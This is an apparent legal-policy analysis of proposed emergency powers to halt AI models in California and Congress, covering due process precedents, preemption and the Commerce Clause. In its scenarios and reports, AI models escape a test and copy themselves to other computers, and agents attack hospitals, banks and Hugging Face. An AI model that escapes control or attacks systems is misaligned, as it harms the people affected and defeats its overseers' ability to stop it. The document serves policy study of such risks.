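### The emergency order in the GovOps report

California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (the "GovOps report") on 18 November. It recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown when there is credible reason to see an imminent catastrophic threat that the company cannot or will not address. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it. The state could also issue other corrective orders, which a company could contest before they took effect.

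The October letter would require the attorney general to sue to stop a model. The emergency power in the GovOps report would let the state stop the model first, and the company would then have to sue to get it running again.

The Governor of California's summary of the recommendations gives this power to "the state" without naming an official. The Office of Emergency Services is one candidate, since it already receives incident reports under SB 53 and runs a 24-hour warning center. The attorney general has more experience defending orders in court but fewer technical staff. A statute would have to name the official and specify whether that official could delegate the decision.

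Reactions to the report were mostly favorable. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a critic of Anthropic's federal draft, who called the report "excellent" and noted its detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, is more doubtful. It objects that words like "emergency" require judgment and leave unclear what evidence is enough. It adds that an order is of little use if nobody has tested how to carry it out or knows which other systems would fail when the model stops.

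"Credible reason" seems a fairly low standard, because an official could have a credible reason to fear an attack that was unlikely. The condition that the company "cannot or will not" address the threat is more demanding, because the official would usually have to contact the company to find out. The company would then have a chance to explain itself, though perhaps only in a phone call.

### When a hearing may follow

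The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's property "without due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. Even a temporary order to stop running a model deprives the developer of the use of its property. Due process usually requires the state to give notice and hold some kind of hearing before it acts.

The US Supreme Court applied the emergency exception in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the storage company wanted a hearing first. The Court held that the city could act at once to protect public health, because the company could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been sound.

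*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies the general test. The federal government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and his written reply, but without a hearing in person. The Court considered three things:

- how much the decision affects the private person or company
- how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
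- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguard

Eldridge lost because the Court thought doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence, and because he could have a full hearing later and receive back pay if he won. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that the family had already lost its home to foreclosure, which back pay would not have undone.

The closest precedent for a shutdown order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine operators argued they should have a hearing first. The Supreme Court upheld the law because protecting public safety justified fast action and the operators could get a prompt review. The government had to answer an operator's request for temporary relief within five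 days, and the operator could later go to court.

The operators also argued that the law gave inspectors too much discretion. The Court disagreed, partly because the law defined an imminent danger as one reasonably expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before anyone could fix the problem. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, but said that mistakes occur in every regulatory program and did not make the procedure unconstitutional.

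A California statute could borrow that definition almost directly. It could let an official halt a model if people outside the company would probably suffer serious harm before the company could fix it and before a judge could hear the case. The second condition would limit the power to cases where going to court first would be too slow.

### How a shutdown order would fare

The reactions collected by Newsroom America concern policy and not due process, so applying these rulings to the GovOps report is an inference.

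Under the first *Mathews* factor, the developer has a lot to lose. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost the developer and its customers $300 million. Eldridge could have received back pay, and the owner of the poultry could have sued for damages, but a developer probably could not recover its losses from California unless the statute allowed it. A court could see that as a reason to require more careful procedures before the state halts a model.

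The second factor depends on the kind of evidence. If an AI agent is breaking into hospital computers, the official can confirm the attack from the hospitals' records, so a hearing would add little. If an evaluator predicts that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a pathogen, there is much more to dispute. Evaluators are still working out how to test for catastrophic risks, unlike doctors, who have standard ways to examine a patient.

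The third factor favors the state, since preventing mass deaths is about as strong an interest as a government can have. But the state has to show both that the danger was grave and that it needed to act before a hearing. Suppose again that an evaluator gives a warning on a Monday about a model due for release on Friday. A judge could hear a request for a temporary restraining order on Wednesday, so an official who halted the release on Monday would have trouble explaining why the state could not wait two days. If the same model had escaped from a test and was copying itself to other computers, waiting until Wednesday could be disastrous.

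A shutdown order would therefore probably survive a due-process challenge if the model was already causing serious harm. It would be much more vulnerable if nobody was about to release the model.

An independent finding would help the state justify halting a model before a judge has ruled. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court let federal regulators suspend an indicted bank president without a prior hearing, partly because a grand jury had separately found probable cause that he had committed a crime. A report by an evaluator independent of both the company and the state could serve a similar purpose. The October letter and the GovOps report both rely on outside evaluators, so a statute could easily require such a report, except perhaps when an attack was already under way.

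Customers would probably have no right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), elderly residents wanted a hearing before the government stopped funding their nursing home, a step that would have forced many of them to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no such right because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that relied on a halted model would be in a similar position. The hospital might still persuade the official to exempt it if the statute allowed exemptions.

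If the model's outputs count as speech, an order that took effect before any judge had seen it would have to satisfy the *Freedman* safeguards as well as due process. The October letter's procedure fits those safeguards better.

### How soon the review would have to come

A hearing after the shutdown satisfies due process only if it comes quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing board suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court held that the board could suspend him without a prior hearing, but that the state had violated due process by not assuring him a prompt one afterward. State law set no deadline for the later hearing and gave the board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so the trainer could have served the whole suspension before the board ruled.

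A developer could face the same problem in California. The usual way to challenge a state agency's order is to ask a court for a writ of administrative mandate, which can take months. Section 1094.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge suspend the order in the meantime, unless that would be against the public interest. Few judges would readily allow a model back into use after the state had called it a catastrophic threat. Unless the legislature set a deadline, a halt "pending judicial review" could therefore last until the model was obsolete.

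California has a procedure for urgent decisions by state agencies, which the legislature could adapt. Under sections 11460.10 to 11460.80 of the Government Code, an agency that has adopted the procedure can order temporary relief in response to an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare. If practicable, the agency must first give the person affected notice and a chance to respond, which can be by telephone. It must also explain the facts behind its decision and start a fuller proceeding within 10 days. The person can go to court immediately. An AI statute could make the order expire on a set date unless a judge extended it.

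The GovOps report's other corrective orders raise fewer difficulties, because if a company can contest an order before it takes effect, the hearing comes at the usual time. The state would have to avoid classifying ordinary disputes as emergencies just to skip that hearing.

### When federal law sends officials to court

Congress has sometimes required officials to go to a judge first, even when people could die. Under 15 U.S.C. 2061, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue in a federal trial court over an "imminently hazardous consumer product", meaning one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. In such a case, the judge can order a recall or have the product seized, but the Commission can't do either by itself. It can order some recalls for less urgent hazards, but only after offering the company a hearing.

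Anthropic's proposal resembles this law because it requires an official to go to court even when the danger is most urgent. The GovOps report takes roughly the opposite approach, letting the state act alone in an emergency and giving companies a chance to object in other cases.

Workplace safety law contains both approaches. If a federal inspector finds an imminent danger in a factory and the employer won't fix it, the Labor Department has to ask a judge for an order. In a mine, an inspector can order people out immediately. Congress evidently thought the dangers of mining left less time to wait for a judge.

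Food law has a condition much like the GovOps report's "cannot or will not". Under 21 U.S.C. 350l, the Food and Drug Administration must give a company the chance to recall dangerous food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distributing the food immediately, and must offer an informal hearing within two days.

The analogy with consumer products has limits, because a day's delay could matter much more for an AI model. Recalling a faulty heater takes days or weeks, so waiting a day for a court hardly affects how many people it injures. A developer can take a model offline within minutes, and a model can attack thousands of computers in an afternoon. But a wrongful shutdown would also affect every user immediately.

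### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without first getting a court ruling. Rozen describes both models as cyber-capable but does not name the statute behind the order.

The Commerce Department, which later lifted the order, usually controls foreign access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rules based on the act let the department require a company by letter to get a license, effective immediately, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022 over sales of advanced AI chips to China. The act exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional or went beyond the act.

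If Commerce relied on that law, Anthropic might have had a good argument that it did not apply. Since 2009 the department has advised that a company does not export anything merely by giving foreign customers computing power over the internet, and a customer who sends questions to Claude never receives the model's weights. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the order's wording and on whether the department thought the models' answers contained controlled technology.

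The order did not ban the models in the United States, but it may have affected users it did not cover. A company that could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign might have had to cut off many others as well. The Atlantic Council called the episode a shutdown of Fable 5.

Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair evaluation process, not to government power over models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presented the order as further evidence that companies needed a more stable regulatory system.

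No court seems to have ruled on the order before Commerce withdrew it, so the episode sets no precedent for what the Constitution allows. California also could not claim the federal government's authority over foreign affairs and exports. But the episode is some evidence of how such powers work in practice. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic depended on the department to reverse it. The withdrawal does not prove that the order was a mistake, since the danger may have passed or Anthropic may have added safeguards.

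### Proposals in Congress

The Senate proposal of September 2026 would have made a similar power permanent, with a right to challenge each decision in federal court. Rozen reports that Congress left for its pre-election break soon afterwards and had not advanced the proposal by late October.

The AI Kill Switch Act also covers models already in use. Its trigger is a risk to human life or the economy. Read literally, this is far broader than the GovOps report's test, because a model that caused a brief fall in the stock market could count as a risk to the economy.

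According to Bureau of AI, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, the day after the GovOps report. It would include targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The table compares these proposals with the two from California.

| Proposal | Who acts | Trigger | When a company gets its hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
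| **October letter** | Attorney general, by suing | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Before the order, from a judge |
| **GovOps report, emergency order** | An official for the state | Credible reason to see an imminent catastrophic threat that the company cannot or will not address | After the shutdown |
| **GovOps report, other orders** | An official for the state | Problems short of an emergency | Before the order takes effect |
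| **Senate proposal** | Federal government | A model it considers unsafe | After the block, in federal court |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | US officials | Risk to human life or the economy | Unclear from news accounts |
| **SAFE AI Act outline** | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Unclear from published summaries |

If a federal bill does not mention court review, a company could usually still sue after an order, but it would be hard to get a judge to suspend the order quickly.

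### The bills of December 2026

Members of California's legislature introduced several AI bills on 7 December, the day it returned. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI, set safety standards and ensure there are emergency plans for shutting down unsafe AI. A power to order a shutdown would be separate from these plans but would achieve little without them.

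The Assure Act comes closer to the GovOps report's recommendation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story, the bill would place outside auditors in AI companies and let state officials stop a model's training in an emergency. It's unclear from this account which officials would act, how soon a judge would review the order, or whether the power would cover models already on sale.

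An order to stop training is easier to reverse than an order to withdraw a product. A developer can save a partly trained model and resume later, so a mistaken order would delay its work and leave computers idle but would not cut off any customers. That would help the state on the first *Mathews* factor. A judge might still ask why the training could not continue for another two days, unless the model had already shown that it could escape.

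Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would instead limit the share of computing power that leading developers spend on recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Developers would also have to wait before using a new model to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill.

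Due process would not normally require the state to hear from each company before setting general limits like these for a whole industry. In *Bi-Metallic Investment v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, and the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to hear every owner first. But Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving labs. If the office changed a limit because of what one of them had done, that company could argue that the change was really an individual decision and that it deserved a hearing.

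In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither candidate for governor had committed to firm policies on AI safety. Xavier Becerra won, and after the GovOps report came out he pledged to work with the legislature from January. He called the report a starting point and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America. In those remarks he supported outside checks but did not say whether he would let an official halt a model before a judge has ruled.

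Even with his support, a bill granting a new power that passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to make it effective immediately. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already had rather than wait for the new session.

### Speed against error and abuse

The best argument for letting an official act first is that some disasters would be over before a hearing. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 for having no emergency response and warned that slower methods such as setting standards might not keep up with AI. OpenAI allegedly did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face called days later. If the first warning comes that late, there may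 be no time to go to a judge. The disparity of risk that Judge Warren saw in the hydrogen bomb case would apply here too.

One argument against letting the state halt a model before a judge has ruled is that officials would tend to do so too often. An official who fails to stop a disaster will be blamed, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits users lose in an unnecessary shutdown. A shutdown can also be dangerous in itself, for example if a hospital depends on the model or a company is using it to repair its own security.

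An official could also abuse the power to halt a model by threatening to use it. A private warning could persuade a company to change a chatbot's political answers without any judge hearing about it. The Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic for its public criticism suggests that such abuse is plausible. Requiring officials to go to court first would force them to state their reasons under oath before halting a model.

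The value of acting quickly depends on how fast the danger is growing. The model in the earlier example has a 2% chance of enabling a $20 billion attack within three months. If that risk is spread evenly over 90 days, the expected loss is $400 million in total, or about $4.4 million a day, while stopping the model costs about $3.3 million a day. If an official can act two days sooner than a court, the public avoids about $8.9 million in expected losses at a cost of $6.7 million, a small net gain. If half of such orders hit harmless models, the average benefit would fall to $4.4 million, less than the cost.

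Now suppose that the model is already attacking banks and has a 10% chance of doing $20 billion in damage in the next two days. Stopping it immediately avoids $2 billion in expected losses. Even if officials were right only once in a hundred times, the average benefit would be $20 million, more than the order's $6.7 million cost. Judging by these numbers, which are invented and leave out the harm from political abuse, an emergency power seems worth having mainly for dangers that develop within hours or a few days.

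California could reduce the disagreement between the two sides by making it faster to get a judge's ruling. Under the state's domestic violence law, every county must keep a judge available at all hours to issue emergency protective orders by telephone. A police officer describes the danger, and the order lasts up to seven days. The legislature could similarly require a judge to be on call for AI emergencies, perhaps with a technical adviser who has security clearance and no ties to the companies.

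A judge on the telephone would hear mostly the state's side and could not examine test results closely. The call would still be a useful check, because an official would have to convince someone outside the agency before the state could halt the model. If no judge answered within an hour or two, the statute could let the official act alone and require a hearing the next day. A court would then rule first in nearly every case, as Anthropic wants, and the state could still act during an attack.

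## Could federal law stop California?

Current federal law probably would not stop California from adopting the court orders that Anthropic proposed in its October letter. No act of Congress specifically regulates the release of AI models on safety grounds, and a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress could block California's law by passing a statute, and Anthropic's federal draft would have done so. Even without a new statute, a California order that shut off a model nationwide could exceed limits that courts have drawn from the Constitution.

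Commentators have written a lot about whether federal law should displace SB 53 and similar laws, but none seems to have applied preemption doctrine to the October letter.

### The three kinds of preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law in three ways:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something.
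- **Field preemption:** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room to add rules.
- **Conflict preemption:** a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

No federal statute expressly forbids states to halt AI models, so a developer has no such provision to cite. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) describes a last-minute attempt that November, also unsuccessful, to add preemption to the annual defense bill. These failures do not prove that Congress wanted states to regulate AI.

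Federal law can bar states from regulating an entire field, as it does with nuclear safety. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a state could not stop a plant because it thought the plant was dangerous. The Court upheld the ban only because California had given an economic reason for it. Congress has not created a comparable system for AI, and developers do not need a federal license for a model as operators do for a reactor.

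A conflict with federal law is also hard to find. No federal law generally requires a developer to release a model, so obeying a California injunction would not break any federal rule. A developer who argued that the injunction obstructed a national policy of leading the world in AI would have to point to a statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that the priorities of federal officials do not displace state law. Courts also usually start by assuming that Congress did not mean to override a state's traditional power to protect health and safety.

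### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge those laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

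A leaked draft of the executive order criticized SB 53 by name, calling it "complex and burdensome" and the suspicion of catastrophic risk behind it "purely speculative", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The signed version instead singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

The order does not invalidate any state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush did not bind Texas, because neither a treaty nor Congress had given him the power to bind the state. The memorandum had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling and reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners. The task force can sue California, but it would need the same legal arguments as a private company.

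Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only within powers that Congress has given them. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its own net neutrality law after the FCC had repealed the federal rules. The FCC had classified broadband in a way that left it without authority to impose such rules, so it could not stop California from imposing them. The FCC's authority over AI developers is even more doubtful. A valid federal disclosure standard would do little to preempt a state law on injunctions, because a company can publish a report and still obey an order not to release a model.

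The Justice Department does not seem to have sued over SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois. xAI has challenged California's training data law and Minnesota's ban on fake nude images, but those are different kinds of rules. The threat of losing federal broadband money may discourage some legislators, though California could argue in court that Congress never attached that condition to the funds.

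### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the main bill that would change the answer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they had released in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), that draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

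The June draft would probably have blocked much of what Anthropic later proposed. It preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and it defined development to include a company's decision before release about whether a model was safe enough. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that courts would have considered a state law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it effectively regulated how they operated, and federal law did not let states add to its rules for them. A California ban on releasing a model until its developer retrained it could similarly regulate training in effect.

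The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks
- auditing or verification by outsiders
- reporting of safety incidents

The clause does not mention court orders against models. It preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law would still apply. Unlike the June draft's freeze, the clause has no end date.

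California could argue that the word "new" in the clause excludes SB 53's duties, which have applied since January 2026. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws the clause is aimed at. A developer would also reply that the clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which would mean little if it covered only laws that did not exist yet.

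If the FRONTIER Act passed, California could probably still give its attorney general the power to seek an injunction. But the state could not require regular risk reports or auditors inside the companies, so it would lose many of the sources of evidence in Anthropic's plan. A developer could also object to an injunction that lasted until an outside evaluator approved the model, because the clause covers requirements to get "certification" or "other approval" in connection with a release.

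The bill would replace some of that evidence. A state attorney general could opt in to receive assessment reports from federally licensed evaluators, and could sue a developer that refused to hire an evaluator or give it access. But those reports might arrive too late. An evaluator that withdrew an earlier favorable finding would have seven days to file a supplemental report. If it did so on a Monday and the developer planned to release the model that Friday, California might not hear until the following week. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the US Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

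Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend a model directly. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary found that the danger continued. Federal officials could not use any other means to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction applies to any "officer, or employee of the United States", which does not include California's attorney general.

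A developer would not have a very strong argument that a California injunction obstructed this system, even if the Secretary had reviewed the same model and decided not to act. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a man could sue under state law after a motorboat propeller killed his wife, even though the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. A formal federal decision that the model should stay in use would be a more serious obstacle for California.

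### The clause in Anthropic's federal draft

Anthropic's federal draft would go further than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim reports that the two treat state frontier AI laws similarly, but that Anthropic also wrote its draft to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

| | FRONTIER Act | Federal draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| **State rules displaced** | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting | State rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
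| **State orders halting a model** | Not mentioned | Barred if the ground is catastrophic risk |
| **State powers kept** | General laws, and rules on AI users, minors and state purchasing | Child safety, civil rights, whistleblower protection and common-law liability |
| **Who could halt a model under the bill** | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| **Effect on the October letter** | The power to seek an injunction probably survives, with less evidence | The power to seek an injunction goes too |

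The clause would therefore have prohibited what Anthropic recommended to Newsom. If California had passed a law based on the October letter and Congress had then passed the federal draft unchanged, the attorney general could no longer have used the state law to stop a model that threatened a catastrophe. An injunction already in force would probably have become unenforceable.

California might give another reason for its orders, as it did with nuclear plants. It could say, for example, that it wanted to protect consumers from unreliable products. But a judge would be unlikely to accept that reason if all the evidence was about pandemics and cyberattacks. The functional approach in *National Meat* would also help the developer.

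The attorney general's existing powers would also be in doubt. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft preserved "state common law on liability". But the Unfair Competition Law is a statute, not common law, and liability usually means paying damages. A developer could argue that the draft would still let courts award damages after a disaster but not halt a model to prevent one.

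California might object that Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because the law told legislatures what they could pass and did not regulate any private person. But the Court said Congress may still preempt state law by giving companies a federal right to do something free of state interference, even if it words the statute as a command to states. Congress could defend Anthropic's clause as giving developers such a right, to operate models unless a federal court blocked them.

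### Anthropic's view of state and federal roles

When Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework in June, its summary of the proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposed preempting state law unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework. The summary said preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate issues outside the specific safety functions that the federal law covered. Anthropic had written the framework mainly for the federal government, but added that action on AI risks could not wait for Washington.

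In a July interview with WIRED, Cesar Fernandez, who heads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, said states should go beyond the disclosure laws of 2025 because "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. But at that point Anthropic still wanted only the federal government to have the power to block models.

The October letter, dated a day before Politico published the federal draft, took a different position. The draft was probably older than the letter, since Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic was offering it as late as September. Anthropic may have changed its mind in between, or it may have wanted California to have the power only until Congress passed a strong federal law. The second explanation would be consistent with the June framework, but published accounts of the letter do not mention such a limit.

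The draft may have been too weak to justify its preemption clause by Anthropic's June standard, because it made it harder to block a dangerous model than one of the framework's options would have. Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had supported overriding state AI safety law only in return for a "very strong federal standard". Mowshowitz replied that the draft did not meet that description.

According to Stanciuc, Cimino called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted to make it clearer that states would keep an important role in standards for independent evaluators and in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". The second role could cover a state law requiring kill switches, but it does not clearly cover a state court order to use one. Cimino made these comments more than a week before the October letter became public, so he was not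 responding to the apparent contradiction. Anthropic could resolve it by removing the bar on state suspensions, or by making the bar apply only after Commerce had taken up a particular case.

### Where the bills stand

Neither text had become law by the congressional election on 3 November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. No news account seems to report a vote on it since then, and no member of Congress seems to have introduced the federal draft.

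Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may struggle to find enough support. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the June discussion draft had drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause may have satisfied some of them.

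If California passed a bill in 2027, the attorney general normally could not use it until January 2028, and Congress could preempt it before then. A developer that disliked the bill would have a reason to lobby Congress to do so.

### An order that halts a model nationwide

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses. A California law that applied to every large developer, wherever it was based, would satisfy that part of the rule.

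An injunction could still have large effects outside California. If a judge in San Francisco ordered a developer to stop running a model, customers in Texas would lose access to it too.

The developer would once have had a better argument, because some courts had read older cases as forbidding almost any state law that controlled business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all of the state's pork came from elsewhere, so farmers in other states would have had to change their barns or stop selling to Californians. The Court upheld the ban, reasoning that many state laws have effects outside the state and that this does not make them invalid.

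*Ross* left limits on state power, because the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions in other states. One such law was at issue in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which resembles an AI injunction more closely than the pork case does. Illinois had let a state official block offers to buy a company's shares if the official considered them unfair. The offers went to shareholders throughout the country, so the official could stop sales between people who had nothing to do with Illinois. The Supreme Court struck down the law because its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits, and added that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere.

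Suppose a court applied that reasoning to the earlier example, in which a three-month delay costs $300 million and prevents $400 million in expected damage from a cyberattack. California has about 12% of the US population. If the costs and benefits were spread evenly across the US population, Californians would avoid only about $48 million in damage, while people in other states would bear $264 million of the cost. The order would look very harmful by that comparison, although it would save the country a net $100 million.

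A judge probably would not do the calculation this way. Courts give states more latitude on safety than on share prices, and a pandemic or cyberattack would not stay within one state. But the example shows why California should base its case on harm to Californians and would need good evidence. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on certain long trucks partly because the state could not show that they were more dangerous than the trucks it allowed.

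The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to compare a law's burdens with its benefits. Five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted to uphold the law because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. A developer could argue that lost sales are easier to compare with damage from cyberattacks than with moral objections, and that an AI injunction would therefore be more vulnerable than the pork ban.

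California has an advantage when the developer is based there, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are, because the state would be regulating what the company did in California, even if customers elsewhere felt the effects. However, in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that California could not require royalties for artists on art sold in other states just because the seller lived in California. A developer could compare those sales to queries sent from Texas and processed on its computers in Virginia. The attorney general would reply that the company's staff controlled those computers from San Francisco.

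A judge could reduce the problem by ordering the developer to block only users in California, but that would give Californians little protection, because someone in Nevada could still use the model to attack a hospital in Los Angeles. Such an order would make more sense if the model endangered its own users. If only a wider order would work, the attorney general should submit evidence showing why.

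Congress could remove the dormant Commerce Clause objection by expressly allowing states to halt AI models, because that doctrine limits states only when Congress has not authorized their actions.

### Export controls and federal contracts

Export controls would rarely conflict with an injunction. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreigners from using a model. If California ordered a developer in that position to keep everyone from using the model, the developer could obey both orders by shutting it off. A developer with a federal license to export a model could also obey an injunction, because the license doesn't require it to export the model.

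Federal export rules could conflict with a California court's order to test a model. Under those rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. If the Commerce Department treated a model's weights as controlled, a judge could not simply order the developer to give them to an evaluator with foreign citizens on staff. The evaluator might need a federal license or a different team.

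California would also have to avoid conducting its own foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because Congress had given the president control over sanctions on that country. An injunction that treated Chinese and British customers differently would invite a similar challenge. An order based on what the model could do, regardless of who used it, would be less vulnerable to that challenge.

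Federal contracts are a bigger difficulty. States may not regulate the federal government's own operations, and this protection sometimes covers its contractors. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not apply its ban on private detention centers to a company holding immigrants for the federal government. The ban would have let the state override a federal agency's decision about how to do its work. If a defense or intelligence agency were using a model under contract, the federal government could make the same argument against a California order to turn the model off.

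SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. An injunction statute could include a similar exception, and the judge could leave a separate copy of the model running for the federal government, though this would not protect the company's sales to anyone else. But a broad exception would defeat the purpose of an order against a model that might escape its developer's control, since the government's copy could escape too. The president might also use the Defense Production Act to require the company to fill a defense order. If that order was valid and the company could not obey both it and the injunction, the federal order would prevail.

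### One national rule or several

Supporters of a national rule argue that developers need to know which requirements apply. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promises a uniform standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The argument is stronger for orders that halt a model than for disclosure requirements. A company can usually send the same report to several states, but if states can halt models, the strictest one could decide what the whole country may use.

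Suppose all 50 states had this power, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly halting a particular safe model. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The real figure would be lower, since most states would probably not sue and their judges would often see the same evidence. Still, a company could win in several courts and have to shut down the model because it lost in one.

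The same reasoning supports having more than one authority. If Commerce failed to act against 40% of dangerous models, and California independently failed to act against 40%, only 16% would get past both. People worried about an irreversible catastrophe will therefore want a second authority, but those who expect most warnings to be false will prefer one decision-maker, to limit wrongful shutdowns.

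Another argument for federal control, Bullock points out, is that federal agencies have far more staff, money and experience with complex regulation than any state, and that Washington is responsible for national security. A state court would have trouble judging classified evidence about a foreign government's plan to steal a model. Bullock nevertheless opposed the June discussion draft's preemption clause. He thought Congress should override state laws issue by issue, and only in exchange for an effective federal equivalent. His strongest practical point is that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a broad clause could lock in the rules of 2026 while the risks grew.

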